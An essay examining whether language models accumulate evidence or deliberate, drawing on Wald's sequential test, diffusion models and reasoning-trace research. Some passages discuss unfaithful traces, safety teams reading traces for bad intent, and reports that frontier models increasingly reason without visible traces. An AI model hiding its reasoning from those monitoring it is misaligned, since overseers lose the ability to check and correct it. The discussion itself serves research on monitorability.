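# Behavioural evidence for deliberation and evidence accumulation in AI systems

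## Evidence accumulation in minds and the way language models answer

In evidence accumulation, a decider keeps a running state that each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from, and chooses based on that state. Since the 1960s psychologists have inferred that people and animals decide this way, mostly by measuring which option they pick and how long they take. Deliberation is a broader notion that means weighing considerations for and against the options before choosing, so that the weighing determines the choice.

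Researchers now ask whether AI systems deliberate or accumulate evidence, most often about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out long working before they answer. Whether the length of that working can be treated the way psychologists treat a person's response time depends on what the psychological theory assumes and on how a language model produces an answer.

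### Wald's test and the two urns

The mathematics of evidence accumulation came from wartime statistics. Alan Turing used sequential methods against the German Enigma cipher. At about the same time, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on the general question of when to stop collecting data and decide, if the data arrive one item at a time. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents his answer, the sequential probability ratio test.

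Urn A holds 60 per cent red balls and 40 per cent blue, and urn B holds the reverse. A player is given one of the urns without being told which, and may draw balls one at a time, replacing each, for as long as it seems worthwhile. At the start the odds are even. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each red ball multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a red ball adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the log odds on A, and a blue ball subtracts the same amount.

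A player who wants to be 95 per cent certain needs odds of 19 to 1. This is a log odds of 2.944, or 7.3 balls' worth of evidence. The player therefore stops as soon as one colour leads by 8, since a lead of 7 gives only 94.5 per cent certainty. At a lead of 8 the odds are about 26 to 1, and the player names the wrong urn in roughly 4 per cent of games.

If the urn is A, a game lasts 37 draws on average. Each draw raises the red lead by an average of 0.2, since the lead goes up one with probability 0.6 and down one with probability 0.4. The game ends at a lead of +8 about 96 per cent of the time and at −8 otherwise, so the average final lead is 7.4, and dividing this by 0.2 gives 37. No game can end before the eighth draw, half are over by the thirtieth, and about 3 per cent run past the hundredth.

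The player only needs to track how many more reds than blues have come up. Eight reds in a row and 44 reds against 36 blues give the same odds, because reds lead by eight in both cases. Psychologists call a number that sums up the evidence so far a decision variable.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this procedure. A player who had to fix the number of draws in advance and choose the majority colour would need between 75 and 80 draws to match the 4 per cent error rate, about twice as many.

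### From the urns to a theory of choice and response time

A similar task to the urn game is to watch a cloud of dots on a screen, where some drift left or right while others move at random, and say which way the dots are going. According to the theory, perception supplies a stream of noisy samples that play the role of the coloured balls. Each sample points weakly one way or the other, and the brain adds them up until the total is large enough to decide. Psychologists call any model of this kind a sequential sampling model. The standard version for two choices is the diffusion model, which is the urn game with very small and very frequent draws, so that the lead wanders continuously instead of in steps.

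Its main parameters have counterparts in the urns. The drift rate is the average speed of accumulation, and depends on how lopsided the urns are. The boundary is the amount of evidence required, which in the urns is a lead of 8. A starting point away from the middle represents a prior leaning towards one answer. Non-decision time covers everything else that takes time, such as seeing the dots and pressing the button. The section on fitting gives the equations. "Diffusion" also has an unrelated meaning in AI. It refers to a family of text generators that produce a passage by revising it over several steps, including DiffusionGemma, the subject of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

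Halving the required lead to 4 shortens the average game from 37 draws to about 13 but lowers accuracy from 96 to about 84 per cent, which illustrates the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If the lead stays at 8 but the urns are harder to tell apart, 55/45 instead of 60/40, accuracy falls to about 83 per cent and the average game takes 53 draws. Somebody who saw only the accuracy could not tell a hasty player with good evidence from a careful player with poor evidence, but somebody who also saw the number of draws could.

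Psychologists took decades to develop Wald's test into a model that fitted people. *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers, 2016) dates the start of this work to Mervyn Stone in 1960. In the early models, as in the urn game, wrong answers have exactly the same distribution of response times as right ones. People almost never behave like that. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reports that errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard or the person is being careful, and faster when the task is easy or the person is in a hurry. Donald Laming showed in 1968 that fast errors appear if the starting point varies between trials, perhaps because people begin sampling before the stimulus appears. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff let the drift rate vary between trials, which produces slow errors. Ratcliff and two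 co-authors later showed that the two kinds of variation together account for both patterns, even when errors switch from slow to fast within one experiment.

Psychologists trust the result mainly because the model has to account for both the share of correct answers and the full distribution of response times, for correct answers and errors alike. A decision has a minimum time but no maximum, so the model must produce times bunched near the fast end with a long tail of slow ones, just as most of the urn games finish by the thirtieth draw but some go past a hundred. If people's times had some other shape, no choice of parameters would make the model fit. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) shows what goes wrong when researchers skip this check. In a letter-discrimination experiment, a version of the model matched the median response times well but missed the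 fastest and slowest responses by several hundred milliseconds.

The distributions also help to separate the parameters. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, lowering the drift rate typically delays the slow end of the distribution about four times as much as the fast end, whereas changing the boundary shifts the slow end only about twice as much. This kind of analysis has changed how researchers explain why older adults respond more slowly than young ones. Ratcliff and colleagues report that, in many tasks, fits of the model attribute the difference to older adults requiring more evidence and having longer non-decision times, rather than to lower-quality evidence.

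Around the turn of the century, neuroscientists gave the model further support when they found that the firing of single cells in monkeys followed much the same course as the model's decision variable. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, also point out that adding up the difference in evidence is the best available method under common assumptions, so evolution may well have favoured it. A fixed boundary is best when the strength of the evidence is constant or known, but when the decider cannot tell in advance how hard the problem is, it can be better to demand less evidence as time goes on. Researchers still disagree about how often people do this.

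Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the diffusion model to quick, single-stage decisions, with average times below 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it does not cover. Ratcliff and colleagues likewise set apart choices that people make with prolonged deliberation, such as which car to buy. Applying the diffusion model to pages of reasoning written by an AI system therefore takes it well beyond the kind of decision on which its reputation rests.

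### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, an operation called attention, and then transforms each list separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

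A forward pass is one trip from the bottom of the stack to the top, and it yields one token. The software picks that token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again. Given the same text, the network computes the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding effects, so two answers to the same question differ mostly because of sampling.

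The depth of a forward pass varies slightly with the length of the input but not with the difficulty of the question. A network with forty layers runs all forty for both "What is two plus two?" and a problem in number theory. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this depth as the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a network can carry out before it must emit a token. At the longest input each model accepts, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models examined and at most 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the input adds only 8 operations in the smallest model and 20 in the largest.

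Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. Some of the newest systems may be exceptions. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a technique that leaves less of the model's thinking visible. Press coverage called the technique "recurrent depth", which means running the activations through the same layers more than once. Sheffield and colleagues quote a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is therefore still fair to describe language models as having limited depth per token, but outsiders cannot check the details for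 every commercial model.

A language model has to write down intermediate results when a calculation has too many successive steps for one forward pass. Within a pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so what the top layers have computed can reach the bottom ones only as a token, which the next pass takes in along with the rest of the text. Companies now routinely train models to work this way. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace (many authors say "chain of thought"), before its answer. The trace ends when the model samples a token that closes it, so its length varies between questions and between attempts at the same question.

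Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the way a language model answers to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and between wipes there is time to read the board and add one word. The person would write down partial results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and much of the thinking done within each ten seconds would never reach the board. In practice, a language model differs from this person because the software keeps the activations of earlier tokens in a cache, and later tokens draw on them. But the cache only saves work, because the network could recompute everything in it from the text.

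### Where evidence could accumulate

Psychologists assume that each decision has one accumulator somewhere in the brain. Evidence could accumulate in three places in a language model, so a claim about accumulation means little unless it specifies which place.

Evidence could accumulate across the input. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave language models a task very like the urn game, showing them one letter per turn of a conversation and then asking which of two target letters had appeared more often. The activations at each turn could in principle encode which letter was ahead and by how much, and the next letter could update that. But a transformer need not keep a running total. Attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones at once, so a model might compute the final tally directly from the whole sequence. Older recurrent networks couldn't do this because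 they pass a state along from token to token. Accumulation across the input also has no stopping rule of its own, since the experimenter usually decides how many letters there are.

Evidence could also accumulate across the layers, with depth taking the place of time. All the evidence is present from the start, but the activations at the last token might favour "urn A" slightly after ten layers, more strongly after twenty, and decisively by the top. In a standard transformer, every pass runs through the same layers, so this process cannot stop early when the evidence is clear or go on longer when it is not. Response times, the main tool psychologists use, would therefore reveal nothing about it.

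The last of the three places is the generated text. A reasoning model might go back over the draws in writing, note that red leads by three, continue, and answer when the lead looks large enough. Every draw is already in the prompt, but human decisions can also involve gathering evidence from information that is fully available. Forstmann and colleagues mention the chess player, who can see the whole position at once but still has to extract what matters from it piece by piece. The generated text is the only one of the three places where the model itself determines how long the process lasts, so an analogue of response time is easiest to find there. The steps are also visible there, though the answer may not depend on text that looks like a running count.

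These possibilities can occur together or interfere with each other. A model might form its tally while taking in the input and then write a trace that merely restates it, or it might form no usable tally until it starts to write. Xue and colleagues favour the second reading for the models they tested. The length of the trace alone does not distinguish these cases.

### Why the attribution matters

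People who use or oversee these systems often treat the trace as a record of reasons. A doctor may check a suggested diagnosis by reading how the model arrived at it, and a safety team may scan traces for signs of bad intent. Both assume that the weighing described in the text settled the answer. Levy and colleagues argue that it often did not, and that the appearance of careful reasoning can raise trust without justifying it. They compare a trace to the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, which a program might write while computing the next number in the series, 42. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain how it does so. If researchers could show that a model's answer comes from considerations that add up across its trace, readers would have better grounds for taking the trace seriously.

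Longer traces cost more and keep users waiting, and developers offer settings that make a model think for longer in the expectation that it will decide better. Longer deliberation can help in the urn game, where raising the required lead from 4 to 8 cuts errors from about 16 per cent to 4 per cent. The improvement comes from the higher boundary. Once the boundary is set, a game that lasts 80 draws ends with the same lead as one that lasts 12, so its answer is exactly as likely to be right. If some urns are harder than others, long games are less accurate on average, because hard urns produce more of them. A long trace on a particular question might therefore be a sign that the answer is less likely to be right, even in a system that accumulates evidence perfectly well. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern on logic puzzles, where harder instances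 drew more tokens and fewer correct answers. For a system that does not accumulate evidence at all, the urn game gives no reason to expect that a longer trace would help.

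## Stating what is claimed and what would count against it

Xue and colleagues conclude from their letter-counting experiments that "thinking constructs the accumulated count that direct responses lack". This could mean only that, once the model has written a trace, its answers match those that counting would give. It could also mean, more strongly, that something in the system holds the count, that the answer comes from that count, or that the model thought the matter over. Different observations would refute each of these four claims.

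### Four claims in one sentence

The weakest claim is descriptive: the system behaves as if it summed the evidence. In the urn game, its choices would depend on how far one colour is ahead of the other, and so would its stopping points if it controls them. Behaviour that no setting of the proposed model can reproduce would refute this claim. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from GPT-4, released in 2023. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Anything that counts to 30 has to pass through 29, so GPT-4 was not behaving like a system that counts and reports the total.

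The more precise a descriptive claim is, the easier it is to refute. Xue and colleagues found that models answering without a trace gave much more weight to recent letters than to early ones. This refutes the claim that the models added up all the letters equally. But an accumulator that leaks, losing part of its total at each step, would also favour recent letters. A researcher who predicts the leak in advance risks being wrong, but one who adds it after seeing the data is only protecting the claim from refutation.

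The representational claim is that some internal state carries the sum, here the lead. It is not enough that an observer could work out the lead from the state, because an observer could also work it out from the text of the prompt. A state that carries the lead should have the same value after any two sequences with the same lead, and should change when a new ball changes the lead. If a supposed record of the lead follows the colour of the last ball whenever the two disagree, it is not a record of the lead. Failing to find such a state is weaker evidence against the claim, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong layers.

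The causal claim is that this state produces the choice. A network could store the lead as a by-product and compute its answer some other way. To test this, researchers can change the state directly, for instance from a red lead of six to a blue lead of six, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, that is strong evidence against the claim, provided that the change altered the stored lead and the network has no second copy elsewhere.

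The deliberation claim is that the system's weighing of considerations determines its choice. It fails if the answer was fixed before the weighing began, or if the answer stays the same however much the considerations change. Deliberation and evidence accumulation can each occur without the other. A person judging which way a cloud of dots is moving adds up evidence without considering any reasons. Someone choosing a flat deliberates without keeping a running total if they think hard about whether a lift is essential, decide that it is, and rule out every building without one.

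The causal claim presupposes the representational one, but otherwise none of the four claims implies another. Researchers can move from one claim to another without noticing, partly because of how they name the parts of their models. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits a model to the choices of people and AI systems in a game of gathering evidence. It calls one part of this model the "internal posterior", a posterior being the probability of each option given the evidence so far. To check the fit, the researchers had the fitted model play full games and compared its performance with that of the original players. A close match supports the descriptive claim, but it does not show that a language model contains anything corresponding to the internal posterior, which is a term in the researchers' equations.

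The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this habit of naming in 1976. As Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts, he called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised programmers tempted to call a piece of code UNDERSTAND to call it G0034 instead, then see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood something. The same test can be applied to fitted models. If the internal posterior were renamed "quantity G0034", the fit would be just as good, but few readers would conclude that researchers had found a belief inside the system.

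### Is successful prediction enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for internal evidence is often misplaced. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to calculate from its physical make-up, and the second is to assume it will work as its designer intended, as people do with alarm clocks. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. Applied to deliberation, the argument would be that a language model weighs reasons if treating it as weighing reasons predicts its choices well enough.

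Dennett anticipates the complaint that this makes attribution too easy. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. A fitted model that only redescribes the choices used to fit it also predicts nothing new. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the further condition that an attribution should unite behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and the desire for food is common to all of them. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so talk of its beliefs adds little. On this view, a claim that a system accumulates evidence would be stronger if it covered letters, coloured balls and conflicting witness statements.

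Dennett also insists that the patterns found in this way are objective. In his example, Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares. Similarly, an engineer who calculated each of a language model's answers from its billions of weights might never notice that sequences with the same lead always received the same answer.

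This position is more modest than it may seem, because Dennett separates two empirical claims. The first is that there is a real pattern in behaviour, and the second is that a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. He regards only the first as established beyond doubt for human beings. Predictive success therefore supports the descriptive claim, and on Dennett's view perhaps the deliberation claim as well, but it leaves the representational claim open. Internals still matter for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions because, as *grokking the intentional stance* argues, a model that has to keep working in new situations should match the causes of the system's behaviour as closely as possible.

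*Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that behaviour can never settle whether a system is intelligent. Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a simple machine. Whenever the questioner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types out its next line. The machine would converse sensibly for the full hour on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

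The urn game needs a much smaller table. With one row for every sequence of up to twenty draws, it would have about two million rows, each containing "draw again", "urn A" or "urn B", and would fit easily on a phone. Someone could fill it in to match Wald's procedure on every choice and every stopping point. The descriptive claim would then be true of the table, but the representational claim would be false, because nothing in the table records that sequences such as red-red-blue and blue-red-red have the same lead. Editing one row would change the response to that sequence only, whereas changing how an accumulator handles a lead of one would affect every sequence that reaches that lead.

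Block allows that something built unlike a person could be intelligent, such as a Martian that reasons by entirely different mechanisms. Differences between a transformer and a brain therefore do not rule out accumulation or deliberation, though some kinds of internal process would.

The obvious objection to Block is that the conversation machine could never exist. By his own rough estimate, it would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but the size of the table is useful when testing an actual network. For games of up to a hundred draws, the urn table would need more than 10^30 rows, so a model that handled long, unfamiliar sequences correctly could not be relying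 on one. Dennett makes a related argument that brains must represent possible situations compactly because the number of them grows so quickly. He calls the reasons for expecting the inner pattern to match the outer one good but not overwhelming.

Ruling out the lookup table still leaves many compact procedures that are not accumulation. A system might wait until the end and count each colour separately, or judge from the last few balls. Block mentions a hybrid machine with a modest store of replies and a bag of tricks, which for a language model is a more realistic alternative to accumulation than the full table.

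### What is computed and how

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, which researchers can use to say exactly where they disagree. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the book's opening chapter, illustrates the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, and it does so because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. For example, buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the items should make no difference. At the algorithmic level, it needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for adding them, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors, or of cogs in an older machine. Marr held that the task alone determines what a system computes, so what it computes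 is largely independent of how it does so.

In the urn game, the computational level specifies the odds on urn A given the balls drawn, which depend only on the lead. One algorithm for finding these odds keeps a running lead. Another sorts the balls into two piles at the end and compares them, which always gives the same answer. Neurons, activations or pebbles could implement either algorithm.

Evidence accumulation is therefore a claim about the algorithm, but much of the evidence offered for it concerns only what the system computes. If a model picks the majority letter with high accuracy, that suggests it computes the majority but does not show whether it does so by accumulating evidence. Ku and colleagues, who apply Marr's scheme to language models, list response times and error patterns among the tools psychologists use to investigate algorithms. These measures can distinguish procedures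 that give the same answers.

In experiments by Xue and colleagues, the number of tokens in the trace grew far more with the number of letters than with coherence, meaning how strongly the letters favoured one target. A system that stops when one target's lead is large enough should finish sooner when the evidence is lopsided, whereas a system that recounts every letter should take longer mainly when there are more letters. The finding fits recounting better. A system that recounts may well keep a running tally, so "accumulated count" can be a fair description, but a running tally is not evidence of a stopping threshold like the one in the diffusion model.

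### Calling the trace "thinking"

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to saying, as many people would, that a reasoning model obviously deliberates because anyone can read it doing so. They call the contents of the trace "intermediate tokens" and argue that words such as "thinking" give users false confidence and lead researchers into unproductive work. They do not dispute that producing the tokens improves answers, but they object to the assumption that the tokens lead to the answer in a way that a reader can follow.

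Their main evidence comes from transformers their group trained on mazes, each paired with the trace, or step-by-step record, that the standard search algorithm A* produces while finding a path. Because the steps of A* follow strict rules, a program could check whether each trace the trained model wrote was valid. Whether a trace was valid correlated only loosely with whether the path was correct, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The group then trained models on swapped traces, each taken from a different maze. Accuracy held steady or rose, and it dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the models needed a consistent pattern to learn from, regardless of its meaning. They report a similar result for existing Llama and Qwen models trained further on question answering, where training on incorrect traces with correct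 answers worked better than training on correct traces.

These experiments show that a network can benefit from a trace whose content is irrelevant, but not that a network trained on relevant traces ignores their content. The maze models are also far simpler than commercial systems. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such negative findings may not apply to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because OpenAI publishes rewritten summaries of its models' traces and withholds the originals.

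For accumulation, the objection means that the words "red leads by three" in a trace are not enough to show that anything in the system is keeping track of that lead. The objection does not apply to evidence from choices or activations, and Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research on how the tokens help the model. A written tally could even be the state that carries the sum, and researchers can test whether the answer depends on the tally by altering it.

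A common defence of using ordinary words such as "reason" for machines is that humans also report their own thinking imperfectly. People often give plausible explanations of their choices that have little to do with what caused them, a finding that Kambhampati and colleagues trace to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. On this view, if we still say that people reason, it is unfair to deny the word to a machine for giving unreliable reports.

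In *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense for ascribing little thoughts*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that two reports can both be inaccurate without coming from similar processes. Jessica adds that words like "reasoning" get their meaning partly from inner experience, because people can tell whether they are really thinking something through or just going through the motions. One commenter saw no reason why reasoning should be inseparable from feeling.

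The defence defeats the argument that a model with an unfaithful trace cannot be reasoning, but it offers no positive evidence that the model is reasoning. Psychologists established evidence accumulation in humans without relying on people's reports. Equal treatment would mean giving AI systems equally demanding tests, and researchers can do this without first settling whether reasoning requires inner experience.

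### How much a passed test is worth

How demanding a test is depends on what would have happened if the claim were false. This idea is the basis of the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence, called severe testing. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) states a minimum requirement: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that severity matters especially for opaque models with many adjustable parameters, which may solve the same task in several ways.

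In one of their examples, described by Mayo, people and image-recognition networks learned to sort objects made of several parts, where the arrangement of the parts determined the category. The experimenters then swapped the parts' positions, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their classification, but the networks did not. High accuracy on the original objects was therefore compatible with two quite different ways of sorting them.

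The value of a test can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of passing if the claim is true divided by the probability of passing if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, just as each red ball multiplied the odds on urn A by 1.5. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that a diffusion model has a 90 per cent chance of fitting a language model's data well if the language model accumulates evidence, and an 80 per cent chance if it does not. The second figure could be that high because the diffusion model is flexible and other processes produce similar data (see the section on rival processes). A good fit would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, which is less than a third of the evidence from a single red ball. It would raise the probability that the language model accumulates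 evidence from 50 per cent to 53 per cent.

Suppose that another test has an 80 per cent chance of a pass if the language model accumulates evidence and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises the probability of accumulation from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. A model that accumulates evidence is less likely to pass this test than the other one, but a pass is much stronger evidence of accumulation.

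| Test (illustrative figures) | Chance of passing if it accumulates | Chance of passing if it does not | Belief after a pass, from 50% | Belief after a pass, from 10% | Belief after a failure, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fit of a flexible model | 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% | 33% |
| Test that separates the rivals | 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% | 20% |

Twelve independent passes on the weaker kind of test would provide as much evidence as one pass on the stronger kind. Twelve good fits of the same flexible model are unlikely to be independent, because a rival process that produces one good fit will probably produce the others too. Even after a pass on the stronger test, a sceptic who started by giving accumulation a 10 per cent probability should raise it only to 31 per cent. Mayo's requirement does not involve prior odds, so people who disagree about how plausible accumulation was before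 the test can still agree that the test was too easy.

Researchers can design a stronger test by finding a case where the rival processes predict different choices. A sequence of ten As followed by four Bs leaves A ahead by six. A system that adds up the letters equally should choose A, while one that judges by the last four should choose B. A sequence in which every stretch favours A would not distinguish them. Researchers can also estimate how likely each process is to pass the test, instead of guessing, by simulating many datasets from each and counting how many pass. Simulating only the favoured model, to check that it can reproduce the data, does not show how often its rival would pass.

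Jeffrey Bowers, replying to Mayo's post, gives the recent example of Centaur, a model of human cognition. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, when tested on data held back from those same experiments. When Bowers and other colleagues changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people recall about seven, and it could produce response times of one millisecond on request. A journal editor declined to publish the criticism, partly on the grounds that nobody should expect Centaur to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answers that limited short-term memory is not an extreme thing to expect from a model of human memory.

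Failed tests need the same scrutiny as passed ones. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, describes a study that concluded that models like GPT-2 were fundamentally worse than people at processing deeply nested sentences. The people had received examples, instructions and feedback, but the model had received none. When another researcher gave language models comparable preparation, they did better than people even on the hardest sentences. The original failure was weak evidence about the models' abilities because a capable model might well have failed too.

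## Choosing a measure of thinking time

Psychologists can time a person's response, but language models have no single obvious equivalent of response time. Researchers have used or proposed four measures: the clock time the model takes to answer, the length of its reasoning trace in tokens, the layer at which its answer settles, and the entropy of its answers (how evenly they split between the options).

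| Measure | What it could capture | What distorts it | What outsiders can get from a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Total computation before the answer | Server load, hardware, network delays | A time, but not the load behind it |
| Trace length | Number of forward passes before the answer | Prompt length, wordiness, repetition, effort settings | Usually a token count, sometimes a summary, rarely the text |
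| Settling layer | Depth of processing within one forward pass | Readouts that work badly on early layers | Nothing |
| Answer entropy | How strongly the model favours one answer | Wording of the question, sampling settings | An estimate, from asking the same question many times |

### Clock time and layer depth

The same question can take a commercial model longer to answer at a busy time of day, because requests may wait in a queue, share hardware and travel over a network. Models also write at different speeds. In *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 308,000 thinking tokens while assessing home videos, the most of any model compared. It took 56 seconds per video, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.

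Some researchers use clock time anyway. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that OpenAI's o3 answered multiple-choice questions about oral surgery in a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 seconds when it was wrong. GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning trace, took 0.2 seconds either way. People also tend to make slow errors on hard problems, but these times alone do not show whether o3 wrote more on the questions it got wrong. Running an open model on a private machine, one request at a time, can remove most of the noise, but clock time is then little more than the token count multiplied by a constant.

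Layer depth can serve as a measure of thinking time when an answer comes from a single forward pass. Researchers apply the model's final output step to the activations at each layer to see which answer scores highest there. The answer counts as settled at the first layer after which the highest-scoring answer no longer changes.

*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (2020) compared how well two kinds of vision network predict human response times. Twenty people judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. Recurrent networks, which process an image over several cycles, predicted people's response times better than ordinary layered networks that could stop partway through their layers. This is a reason not to assume that layers correspond to moments in time, though it doesn't rule out layer depth as a measure for language models.

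Depth also has a technical problem. The output step works on the activations of the last layer, and an early layer may hold the answer in a form that this step cannot read. The answer would then seem to settle later than it did. The section on tracking the forming decision covers better readouts.

### Entropy and Hick's law

For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the urn game, a player who is one red ball ahead should give urn A a probability of 0.6, which makes the entropy 0.97 bits. With a lead of eight, the probability is 0.96 and the entropy is 0.23 bits.

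Hick's law, which the psychologist William Hick proposed in 1952, holds that people's response times rise in a straight line with entropy. When people have to press one of several equally likely keys, each doubling of the number of keys adds one bit of entropy and roughly the same amount of time.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the law to Centaur, the model whose digit recall Bowers and colleagues criticised. They had made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices. They computed the entropy of Centaur's predictions for a subset of the experiments and used it to predict nearly four million human response times. The resulting statistical model explained 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 75 per cent using entropies from the original Llama and 77 per cent using entropies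 from existing cognitive models. These percentages include variance explained by the statistical model's grouping terms, which usually capture differences such as some participants being slower than others. Entropy alone therefore explains less than 87 per cent, but the comparison still favours Centaur.

The result concerns how long people take. Centaur produces its probabilities in one forward pass whether a choice is easy or hard, so its entropy does not measure how long Centaur takes.

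Entropy is also a poor substitute for response time when fitting a diffusion model. It is calculated from the choice probabilities, so unlike response time, it cannot be used to distinguish a hasty player from a careful one. Its proper use is to measure how strongly a system favours one answer. For a reasoning model, researchers have to estimate entropy by running the whole question many times, because the model usually gives one answer a probability close to 1 once its reasoning trace is complete.

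### Trace length

Most researchers who study reasoning models measure thinking time by trace length. Token counts depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are easier to compare between questions given to the same model than between models.

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the trace length at which a model was most likely to be right. Each problem corresponded to a simple machine that moves from one state to another. The best length increased with the number of moves a problem required, but it did not depend on how many states the machine had. This suggests that trace length, as in the letter counting of Xue and colleagues, reflects the number of steps in a procedure more than how soon the evidence reaches a boundary.

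Long traces can also accompany wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models could work out what people believe. Wrong answers clustered among the extremely long responses, most clearly on the hardest of three sets of problems. People may show the opposite pattern on some tasks, as the section on testing for deliberation explains. A trace may also continue after the answer is fixed inside the model. A later section covers this pattern, called early commitment.

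Effort settings can greatly change the length of a reasoning trace. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort raised the cost of its reasoning nearly thirtyfold, and moving it to medium raised the cost more than a hundredfold. Small changes to the task can also affect trace length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when one option was the default. Researchers therefore need to hold the effort setting constant and report it.

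For closed models, outsiders can usually count the reasoning tokens but not read them. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill customers for reasoning tokens. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* leaves o3 and o4-mini out of its analysis of response lengths because OpenAI does not disclose their actual reasoning. A researcher who has only the count cannot tell a long calculation from one that keeps repeating itself.

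In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a short trace is becoming weaker evidence that a problem needed little computation.

### Do long traces match long human response times?

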